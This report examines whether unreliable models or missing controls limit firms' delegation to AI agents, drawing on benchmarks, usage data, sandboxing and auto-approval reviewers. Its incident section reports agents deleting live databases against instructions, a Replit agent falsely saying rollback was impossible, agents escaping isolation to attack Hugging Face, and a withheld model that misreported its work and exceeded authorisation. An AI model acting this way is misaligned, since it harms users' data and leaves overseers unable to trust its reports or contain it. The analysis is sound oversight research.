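Tests can also make agents look worse than they would be in a firm. METR gives its agents no more background than a new contractor would have, whereas a firm can supply its own documents and past cases. Rabanser and colleagues used only one software setup for each benchmark, and a different setup might have made agents built on the same models more reliable.

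Refunds in τ-bench are simulated, so a wrong one loses no real money. The benchmark's violation rates are for an agent without most of the controls a retailer could add, such as a supervisor who samples cases or an accounts department that recovers bad payments. Rabanser and colleagues also leave out deliberate attacks, which a public refund agent would certainly face.

The tests show that agents fail too often to do some work unattended, and that their failures are often unpredictable. But the tests don't measure a firm's losses from those failures or what its controls would catch, so they can't show that unreliability, rather than missing controls, is what keeps a particular firm from giving agents autonomy.

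## Usage records and what changed when controls were added

Benchmarks don't measure how much freedom people give agents in their own work. The makers of coding agents can record how long an agent ran, who approved its actions and how often a person stepped in. They have also changed their products' controls several times since late 2025, which gives a rough test of whether people delegate more when controls improve. Nearly all of these records come from companies that sell agents, and most concern software.

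### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

For its February 2026 study, Anthropic used data from Claude Code, where it could follow whole sessions, and from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. In the API data, it could see only separate tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message). It sampled 998,481 of these calls and had Claude judge each one from its context.

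The researchers measured the length of each Claude Code turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

People with more experience of Claude Code also supervised it differently.

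| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. But a user who lets the agent do more in each turn also has more to interrupt, and not every interruption corrects a mistake. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

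The agent often stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its pauses it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. Missing passwords or access accounted for 12% of pauses, and approval for 11%. Many of these pauses would therefore remain even with perfect permission systems, because the agent stopped to find out what the user wanted.

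In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval, and 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 125 actions a day would average one irreversible action daily. At most 73% of calls had a person involved. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, probably in part because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

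The low share of irreversible actions could mean firms keep agents away from them. It could also reflect the kind of work agents do, since software made up nearly half the sample and a programmer can usually undo an edit to code. Sampling individual calls also gives extra weight to agents that take many small steps. Even if firms hold agents back from irreversible actions, the data don't show whether they distrust the model or lack a way to contain its mistakes.

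### Does the growth show a deployment overhang?

The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. This counts against the view that model capability alone determines autonomy, because the longest turns should then have grown in jumps, one with each new model. Anthropic concludes from the smooth growth that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

But a new model may shorten turns by doing the same jobs faster and also lengthen them because users give it harder jobs. Users may also need weeks of experience to notice that a new model fails less often, in which case autonomy would rise gradually even if reliability were what limited it. Controls could produce smooth growth too. Anthropic released a sandbox for Claude Code in October 2025, near the start of the increase, and users may have adopted it gradually. The published figures do not separate sessions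 that used the sandbox from those that did not.

Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the growth comes from a very small share of turns, and the typical turn shows no sign of growing autonomy. This doesn't refute an overhang, since a task like renaming a function takes seconds however much freedom the agent has.

From mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this happened because its user base doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. If so, a change in users and projects could also have lengthened the longest turns in the autumn.

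Anthropic also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code as evidence of an overhang. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This fits the reliability explanation at least as well, because people intervened less as the agent succeeded more.

The difference between new and experienced users is better evidence that something other than the model matters, since both groups can use the same models. But the auto-approve data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably quit long before reaching that number. Those who stayed had also seen several months of product improvements, and some may simply have discovered the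 auto-approve setting.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers conclude that they can safely use it more. Its study makes a reasonable case that people do not extend autonomy as soon as a model can handle it. The size of this overhang is much less certain, because the study has no data on how much harm the agents' mistakes caused. A firm cannot tell from the length of a turn whether letting the agent continue would have been wise.

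### Later usage records

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares three groups that use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work: people with personal accounts, people at other organisations and OpenAI's staff. The figures below are for mid-June 2026. Output tokens are the units of text the models produce, and a *skill* is a set of reusable instructions or tools for a recurring job.

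| | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output tokens from Codex, not ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, usage would look similar wherever people had the same model. They attribute the differences to factors such as access to files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and ways of reviewing the output. OpenAI is an unusual workplace, however, because its staff have no limit on how much AI they use, know the models well and share techniques. The comparison therefore weakens the case that only the model matters, but it does not show that controls make the difference. It also measures how much work people give to agents,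 and even someone who gives Codex a lot of work may still approve every risky step.

Even at OpenAI, most people did not keep agents running all day. On 11 June, the median employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours, while an employee at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day by using several agents in parallel. OpenAI had few of the usual obstacles to using agents, so the limit on the typical employee could have been the model's reliability, the time needed to review its work, or a shortage of suitable tasks.

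Individual users did begin to ask for larger pieces of work. The share who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. An automatic classifier estimated these times for a small sample of users who had let OpenAI train on their data. The figure is based on requests, so it includes jobs the agent failed and jobs someone checked line by line afterwards.

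Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt from people who appeared to be experts in the task, compared with five for novices. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate or more expert users.

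Experts still set off more actions when Anthropic compared people doing similar work in the same month with the same family of models. This is hard to explain by the model's reliability alone, but it fits the verification explanation, since someone who understands the returns policy can tell an agent exactly what to do and notice when it goes wrong. However, the expertise ratings came from the same transcripts and were based partly on what users asked the agent to verify, so part of the link comes from how expertise was measured.

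Researchers outside the AI companies can use only public data. The newsletter Resilient Cyber describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute of 177,000 tools that connect agents to other software. Tools that take actions grew from 27% to 65% of use in 16 months, so agents increasingly do things that can cause harm. The figures do not show how many of those actions a person approved.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* counts pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub and finds that 91.5% of Claude Code's were merged into the main code, against 43.3% for Jules, another coding agent. Amplifying warns that where few of the changes have a human reviewer, a high merge rate means that the agent is merging its own work. In those cases, the rate doesn't show that people trust the agent's work.

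### What sandboxing changed

Sandboxing is a fairly clean test of the controls explanation because it changes what an agent can reach without changing the model. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced sandboxing to Claude Code that October. Anthropic worried that constant permission requests were causing *approval fatigue*, where people stop reading what they approve.

The sandbox restricts the folders in which the agent can change files and the internet addresses it can contact. Both restrictions are needed. Without the network restriction, an agent that obeys a hidden malicious instruction could send private keys to a stranger, and without the file restriction it could tamper with the system and gain network access. Within these limits, the agent works without asking permission.

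According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%. Users had been approving about 93% of requests. At those rates, a user who would have seen 100 requests and refused seven now sees 16. If the sandbox removed only requests the user would have approved, and the user reads the rest as carefully as before, the user would refuse seven of those 16. A much lower refusal rate would suggest that the sandbox had also made some dangerous actions harmless, or that users were still approving requests without reading them carefully. Anthropic reports no separate refusal rate for sandboxed sessions.

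Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, had a similar problem. Users could list commands for the agent to run without asking, but these lists often gave it more permission than intended, according to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*. Cursor instead let agents run commands automatically in a sandbox without network access. Sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026).

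Cursor later gave some agents their own isolated virtual machines. According to a session described in Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), these agents produced more than 30% of Cursor's internal merged pull requests. The machines limit the damage from mistakes, but they also let an agent open a browser and test its own changes, so better verification may explain this share as much as isolation does.

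These changes show that people will drop approval gates when something else limits the damage, even if the model is no more reliable. This applies less well to the retailer's refund agent. A sandbox lets a coding agent work freely because it contains the agent's mistakes, but a refund is useful only if real money leaves the firm. The retailer could test the agent on a copy of the order database, but once it let the agent pay real refunds, it would need a spending cap or a way to recover the money.

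### Automatic approval

Some useful actions have to reach outside the sandbox, and agent makers have begun using a second AI model to approve them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview of such a system in March, and OpenAI released a similar one, Auto-review, for Codex in April.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets the agent read files and edit code inside the project without review, because these actions either change nothing or are easy to reverse. A classifier examines all other actions in two stages. A fast filter, designed to err towards blocking too much, stops anything suspicious, and a slower check then reasons about whether the user authorised it. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve something dangerous. After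 three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns the decision to a person.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the remaining 720 and refuses seven. In four of those cases the agent finds a safer way to continue, and in three it stops and asks the user, who would otherwise have faced all 720 requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox stays the same and only the approver changes.

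Both companies report how often their reviewers make mistakes. An action is *overeager* when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless or user-approved actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 actions | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
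| Other dangerous actions missed | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 0.7% of synthetic attacks through hidden instructions |

The test sets differ too much to show which reviewer is better. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate of Anthropic's classifier for overeager actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who wrote "clean up the PR" had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls auto mode arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, but few people did so in its experiment with paid testers.

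One security test allows a comparison between adding a control and changing the model. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, tried 72 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and ran each one ten times. The attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to the computer. Adding the Auto-review control reduced that to 5.83%. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, even with permission checks switched off. Auto-review therefore cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about two-thirds, while changing to Anthropic's models eliminated almost all of them. The test covered one type of failure and a competitor paid for it, so it doesn't show that better models always reduce risk more than better controls do.

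Automatic approval also depends on how good the models are. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risks and what the user intended. Firms may therefore have lacked this control partly because earlier models were not good enough to provide it, so it is hard to attribute the result to missing controls or unreliable models alone.

### Whether people then delegated more

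Removing approval requests does not necessarily give an agent much more freedom in practice. By August 2026, Anthropic put the approval rate for permission requests at 97%. Some users were probably approving without reading, since users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Where a person approves everything anyway, automatic approval changes the formal rules to match what the agent could already do.

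Many users had also removed the checks themselves. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with the word "python". A lack of good controls had not stopped these people from giving agents autonomy, so for them an automatic reviewer adds a restriction.

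*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them (28%), the user had turned on automatic approval of everything, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. That is close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start without checks, but the reports can't show how much the setting raises the risk, because they cover other products and don't count sessions in which nothing went wrong. In 31 reports, the approval request showed the user a command but not what it would do to the files, so even a careful person could not have judged it.

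Other users probably did delegate more. By the end of April, most of the tokens OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app came from Auto-review mode. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. The engineer said only auto mode made this possible. Anthropic also reports that people at companies who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. But Anthropic chose the customers it quoted, and engineers who adopt a new mode early may already have been more productive.

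Self-selection also affects the safety comparison. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual approval could still look safer across all sessions. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, flagged sessions with such harm would make up 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions. Users may also save manual approval for riskier work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little is known about whether developers who grant more autonomy also examine an agent's actions more carefully.

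Anthropic's own engineers now delegate more to Claude. The company writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but such access is now routine. It credits both safeguards and model training with making failures less likely, so this case doesn't show how much of the change came from better controls and how much from more reliable models.

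A change in Claude Code's default settings could provide a better test. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, but left it optional for enterprise customers. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). For some weeks, similar users had the same models but different defaults. If delegated tasks grew faster on the plans that switched in August, the control probably caused the difference. Counting sessions in auto mode would not show this, because the count now includes anyone who leaves the default alone.

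Sessions configured for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, are an exception and still start with manual approval. The model is no less reliable in those sessions, so the reason must be the stakes, the law or what an auditor would accept.

### Governance tools and projects in production

Vendors of governance software make a stronger claim than the makers of coding agents. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) reports that companies using AI governance tools put over 12 times more AI projects into production, and that those using evaluation tools put nearly six times more. The figures come from records of how more than 20,000 customers used the company's platform, mostly between November 2024 and October 2025. Databricks, which sells both kinds of tool, calls governance "the precondition" for deploying agents at scale.

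These records show what customers did, so they are better evidence than a survey of what executives believe. But SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the link as a correlation and reports that the 12-fold figure compares users of governance tools with the average firm. The customers range from start-ups to some of the world's largest companies, and Databricks describes no adjustment for size. A bank with 50 data teams will have more projects than a start-up with one and is also more likely to buy governance software.

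The same result could appear even if the tool had no effect. Suppose 90 firms have one AI project each and ten firms have 12 each. The ten larger users buy a governance tool because they can no longer keep track of their projects, and the others don't. Firms with the tool now have 12 times as many projects as firms without it, even though the tool didn't help launch any of them. Some governance features, such as limits on how many requests an application can send, are also mainly useful after launch, when the application has real users.

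The number of projects is also a poor measure of autonomy, because governance tools might help a company launch many more document-summarising assistants while its agents still wait for approval. Use of Databricks' own governance product grew sevenfold during 2025, which shows that customers wanted such tools but not what they did with them.

A randomised trial would settle the question. Databricks could give the governance tool immediately to a random half of the companies that have asked for it and make the other half wait six months, with both groups using the same models. It would then compare which actions each group's agents may take without approval, and how much their mistakes cost. If a trial were impractical, Databricks could use its existing records to compare each company before and after it bought the tool with companies of similar size that bought it later. If a company's projects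 were already multiplying before the purchase, the growth more likely led to the purchase than resulted from it.

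## Incidents and what firms did afterwards

Incidents provide a rougher test than a randomised trial. After an agent causes harm, a firm must decide whether to change the model, add controls or give the agent less autonomy. We can compare the cases by asking whether a better model (one that follows its instructions more reliably) would have avoided the harm, whether an ordinary permission or backup would have avoided it, and what the firm did next.

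| Case | Better model? | Ordinary control? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes, by obeying a freeze | Yes, by keeping the agent away from live data | Replit added controls |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Probably | Yes, through narrower permissions or a second reviewer | Amazon required more approvals |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes, by obeying a ban on destructive commands | Yes, through narrower access | PocketOS recovered with its cloud provider's help |
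| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | No, because containment failed | OpenAI paused some training, added controls and changed how it trains models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes, its predecessor did better | Only in part | OpenAI withheld the model |

The last case is a cancelled release, and it shows what a developer does when it finds the problem before customers do.

### Two deleted databases

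In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a software-building platform. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on changes to the live system. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data manually.

The model would have left the database alone if it had obeyed the freeze. Blocking access to live data would also have protected the database, even with a weaker model, and Replit chose this remedy. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from those used by customers. Replit also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. NDTV reports that Masad also promised a refund and a postmortem. Masad did not announce a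 change of model. Of the measures he announced, only the planning mode reduces the agent's autonomy, and only for users who choose it.

The agent's mistake about the rollback is harder to fix with controls. The rollback could recover the data, but Lemkin could easily have given up on it because the agent said it was useless. He told Fortune that the lesson was to challenge such statements. A firm can also show the state of its backups on a screen that doesn't depend on the agent, but it will only think to do this if it expects false reports.

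Nine months later, a much stronger model made a similar mistake. PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use for reservations and payments. Its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found that its login details did not match. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), the agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the live database and its backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some customers cannot run their businesses without the software.

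Opus 4.6 could often finish tasks that take people hours, but it broke a simple rule against running destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

Crane nevertheless put more of the blame on the systems around the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes three weaknesses:

- Railway's interface let a single request delete a volume and its backups without confirmation.
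- The backups sat on the same volume as the live data.
- Access tokens (passwords for programs) had such broad permissions that an agent in the test environment could reach the live one.

Requiring confirmation might not have stopped the agent from deleting the volume, because the agent could have confirmed the request itself. A token limited to the test environment would have prevented the deletion, and a backup stored elsewhere would have made it reversible whatever the model did.

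PocketOS first tried to rebuild its records by hand. PC Gamer reports that Railway then stepped in and recovered the data. This is only a partial answer to the third question, because recovering data is a separate decision from choosing what an agent may do next.

At both companies, the limit was a rule the agent was supposed to follow, and apparently nothing in the surrounding systems enforced it. Most builders in Lyu and colleagues' survey already considered it effective to enforce high-risk limits outside an agent's instructions. The two deletions show why, and they favour the controls explanation because the remedy was well known, easy to apply and independent of the model.

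### Amazon's outages and its new approvals

In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs failed for 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

Amazon disputes that AI caused the outage. In a public statement, it blames a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change. It describes the event as extremely limited, saying that one service failed in one of its 39 regions and that no customer asked about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

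The Decoder reports that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them, so Kiro had whatever access its engineer had. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* adds that the engineers in this outage and an earlier one did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon normally requires. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer who set the task may be a poor judge of whether its plan is safe.

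Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are compatible. A more careful model might not have rebuilt the whole environment to make a change, and a role with narrower permissions would have stopped it. Amazon responded by tightening access. It required peer review before anyone could change live systems, and it trained its staff. Peer review is a control, but it also reduces the autonomy of an agent that previously needed only one engineer's permission.

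Amazon then seems to have gone further. After more outages, it held an engineering meeting in March 2026. According to Tessl, a vendor that writes about AI coding, an internal memo cited by the Financial Times listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the contributing factors. The remedy was to have senior staff review AI-assisted changes before they reached live systems. This rule seems at odds with Amazon's earlier position that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, though the later outages may have had different causes.

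Some Amazon engineers gave the Financial Times another explanation, saying that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle each day. If so, the senior reviews add work for teams that are already short of people, and the time they take could become a reason to build automatic checks instead.

### When containment failed

Narrower access would probably have prevented the incidents at Replit, PocketOS and Amazon. Restricted access did not prevent the one at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted several days. They appeared to be trying mainly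 to find out how the evaluation was scored.

OpenAI had already isolated these agents, but the containment failed. The company has since concluded that isolated environments alone cannot contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Better controls therefore cannot always make up for a model's bad conduct. A more capable model with the same motive would have been harder to contain, so the improvement that mattered was in the agents' behavior.

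OpenAI responded in all three ways.

- It withdrew autonomy for a time. OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. On 28 August it restarted one of those runs under new safety and security requirements.
- It added controls, including stricter isolation, limits on network access and more monitoring. By November it monitored every internal use of its models that involved tools.
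- It changed the models, by strengthening alignment training, which teaches a model to act as people intend. OpenAI also made models pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use them.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for the new safeguards. Early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity capability. The break-in alone would probably have led to a smaller response. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes layers of protection that combine alignment with sandboxes, blocking and monitoring, so the company now treats both better model behavior and better controls as necessary.

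Few firms face the same problem. These agents were taking a test of hacking ability, while a retailer's refund agent has a much narrower job. Smaller incidents do occur at work. In Lyu and colleagues' study, for example, an agent got around a ban on broadcasting messages. Ordinary permissions probably still contain most agents, but a firm can't assume that a sandbox that contained last year's model will contain the next one.

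### A release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a release because of the model itself. It had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and Codex in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

The new model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work, in a statement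 quoted in *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026).

The two changes may be connected. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A persistent agent is less likely to stop when the only ways left to finish a job are unauthorised.

Of these cases, this one best supports the reliability explanation. OpenAI had an automatic reviewer for risky actions and closely monitored its models, but still judged the model unfit to release. Tighter permissions could have blocked many of the unauthorised actions, but they would have done less about the false reports, which can mislead a person into accepting unfinished work or, as at Replit, into thinking a recovery system is useless.

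Reliability can evidently fall from one version to the next. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had improved on this kind of conduct. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* cites OpenAI's results from a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra raised about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. It never tried to get around the automatic reviewer, whereas Sol's rate was 5%. Weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, its planned successor did worse on two evaluations that Kanchwala (2026) describes in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Firms therefore need to retest an agent's conduct, as well as its accuracy, before giving a new model the old one's permissions.

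Timing may have influenced the decision too. OpenAI was still dealing with the Hugging Face incident, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. A developer under less scrutiny might have released the same model with narrower permissions. OpenAI was also deciding for all its customers, including those with no controls of their own, so its standard should be stricter than that of a single firm with good controls. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

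### Adoption ahead of controls

The deletions at Replit and PocketOS suggest that missing controls have not kept firms from using agents. In both cases, an agent could reach live data before anyone had built the barrier that would have protected it. According to TechSpot, Railway was even encouraging customers to use coding agents while its interface still let a single request delete a database and its backups.

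Amazon also pushed adoption, with a company goal of 80% weekly use of AI tools, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026). Such a target rewards managers for getting people to use an agent but gives them no reason to wait for narrower permissions. Outside firms, the personal agent OpenClaw spread quickly in early 2026 with few controls. Its spread is weaker evidence about companies because people don't have to persuade a security department before giving an agent access to their personal computers.

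These cases are evidence against the claim that missing controls prevent use. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that missing controls make careful firms withhold autonomy, because a list of incidents leaves out the firms that held back, as does a survey of firms with working agents.

A firm may also be unaware that a control is missing. If nobody at PocketOS had realised how much access the token gave, the gap could not have influenced how much autonomy the company gave its agent until the deletion exposed it. This fits the responses at Replit and Amazon, which both tightened access to live systems after an incident showed what an agent could reach. Missing controls may therefore limit the autonomy firms give agents more after an incident than before one.

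### What incidents cannot show

The answer to the first two questions is nearly always yes. Harm occurs only when the model does something wrong and nothing stops it, so in hindsight either a better model or some control would usually have prevented it. The Hugging Face break-in is informative because ordinary controls were already in place and failed. For most other incidents, it is more useful to compare how difficult each remedy would have been beforehand. PocketOS could not have made Claude follow instructions more reliably, but it could easily have stored a backup elsewhere at any time.

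For the third question, it also matters whether a company trains its own model. A company that uses a supplier's model can't retrain it, so it adds controls whatever it thinks caused the incident. OpenAI trains its own models, and it changed both the model and the controls. A company that uses a supplier's model could still switch to another one or remove the agent from live systems. Doing neither suggests some confidence that the model is good enough once it has limits.

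Incident reports also omit the number of tasks that went well. Suppose agents delete ten important databases in a year, at a cost of $1 million each. If they made 10,000 changes to live databases that year, the expected loss is $1,000 per change, and few firms should let agents make them. If they made 100 million changes, the expected loss is 10 cents per change. The news coverage would look the same in both cases. To judge agents fairly, a firm also needs to know how often engineers delete databases by mistake, and those errors rarely make the news.

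Reporting is also selective. A nine-second deletion is more likely to make the news than 400 slightly wrong refunds, which might never be known outside the accounts department. Axios has reported that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents, according to a video headline on the page of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Whatever that number includes, the few well-known cases are a tiny and unusual part of it.

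Incident databases inherit this bias and can add errors. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a database entry with an AI-written summary, attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". Crane's account gives much more weight to the broad token and the badly placed backups. A researcher tallying causes would therefore record a model failure from the summary but could record a control failure from Crane's account.

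Each party has reasons to favor a particular cause. Amazon makes Kiro, so blaming user error protects its product. Crane had to explain lost records to customers, which is easier if the fault lies with Railway and Cursor. California is suing OpenAI over the break-in, so OpenAI has legal reasons to be careful about what it admits. Their accounts may still be true, but each party has the least incentive to blame the part of the system it is responsible for, which is also the part it knows best.

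The agents' own explanations don't establish the cause either. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and Crane published what he called a written confession from the agent at PocketOS. A model produces such text when someone asks it what went wrong, and the text may not describe what caused the action. After all, Replit's agent had just given Lemkin a wrong answer about the rollback.

Outside investigators can do better, given enough access. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the July incident. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that some matters remained undisclosed afterwards. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to read complete transcripts, interview staff, search the training data and run the same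 models again in similar situations. Repeat runs would be especially useful for distinguishing between unreliable models and missing controls as explanations. An investigator could give the PocketOS task to Opus 4.6 a thousand times with a narrower token, then to a newer model a thousand times with the original token, and compare how often each still lost the data.

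## How fast delegation is growing, and what forecasts assume

Repeated surveys can show whether firms give agents more work when models improve, new tools arrive or incidents make the news. Most count the firms that use agents, but the few that measure what agents may do without approval show a different trend.

### Growth in use

KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, surveys leaders of US companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue every quarter. These are the shares that reported deploying agents:

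| Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 33% | 42% | 26% | 54% | 53% | 62% |

The first and third figures come from KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025), and the second from HRO Today. The fall to 26% is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 130 respondents a quarter, but companies probably did not shut down more than a third of their agents in the autumn and restart them in the winter. KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) attributes the fall partly to leaders adopting stricter definitions of an agent.

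Deployment then reached 54%, according to KPMG's *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026), and barely changed in its *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026). The latest rise, to 62%, is hard to interpret because KPMG describes that figure both as companies deploying agents and as companies "building, testing, or deploying" them, which could include a company with only a prototype. KPMG's figures for multi-agent systems are also inconsistent. In June, it said the share of companies coordinating multiple agents had doubled from 9% to 18%. In September, it said 25% were developing or using multi-agent systems, up from 6% in each of the previous two quarters.

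Other surveys show agent use growing at very different speeds. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other technology workers. The share using agents at work rose from 31% to 59% in a year, and the share using them daily rose from 14% to 37% (Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*). Among the IT leaders in Confluent's survey, the share with agents in production rose only from 29% to 32%.

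### Growth in autonomy

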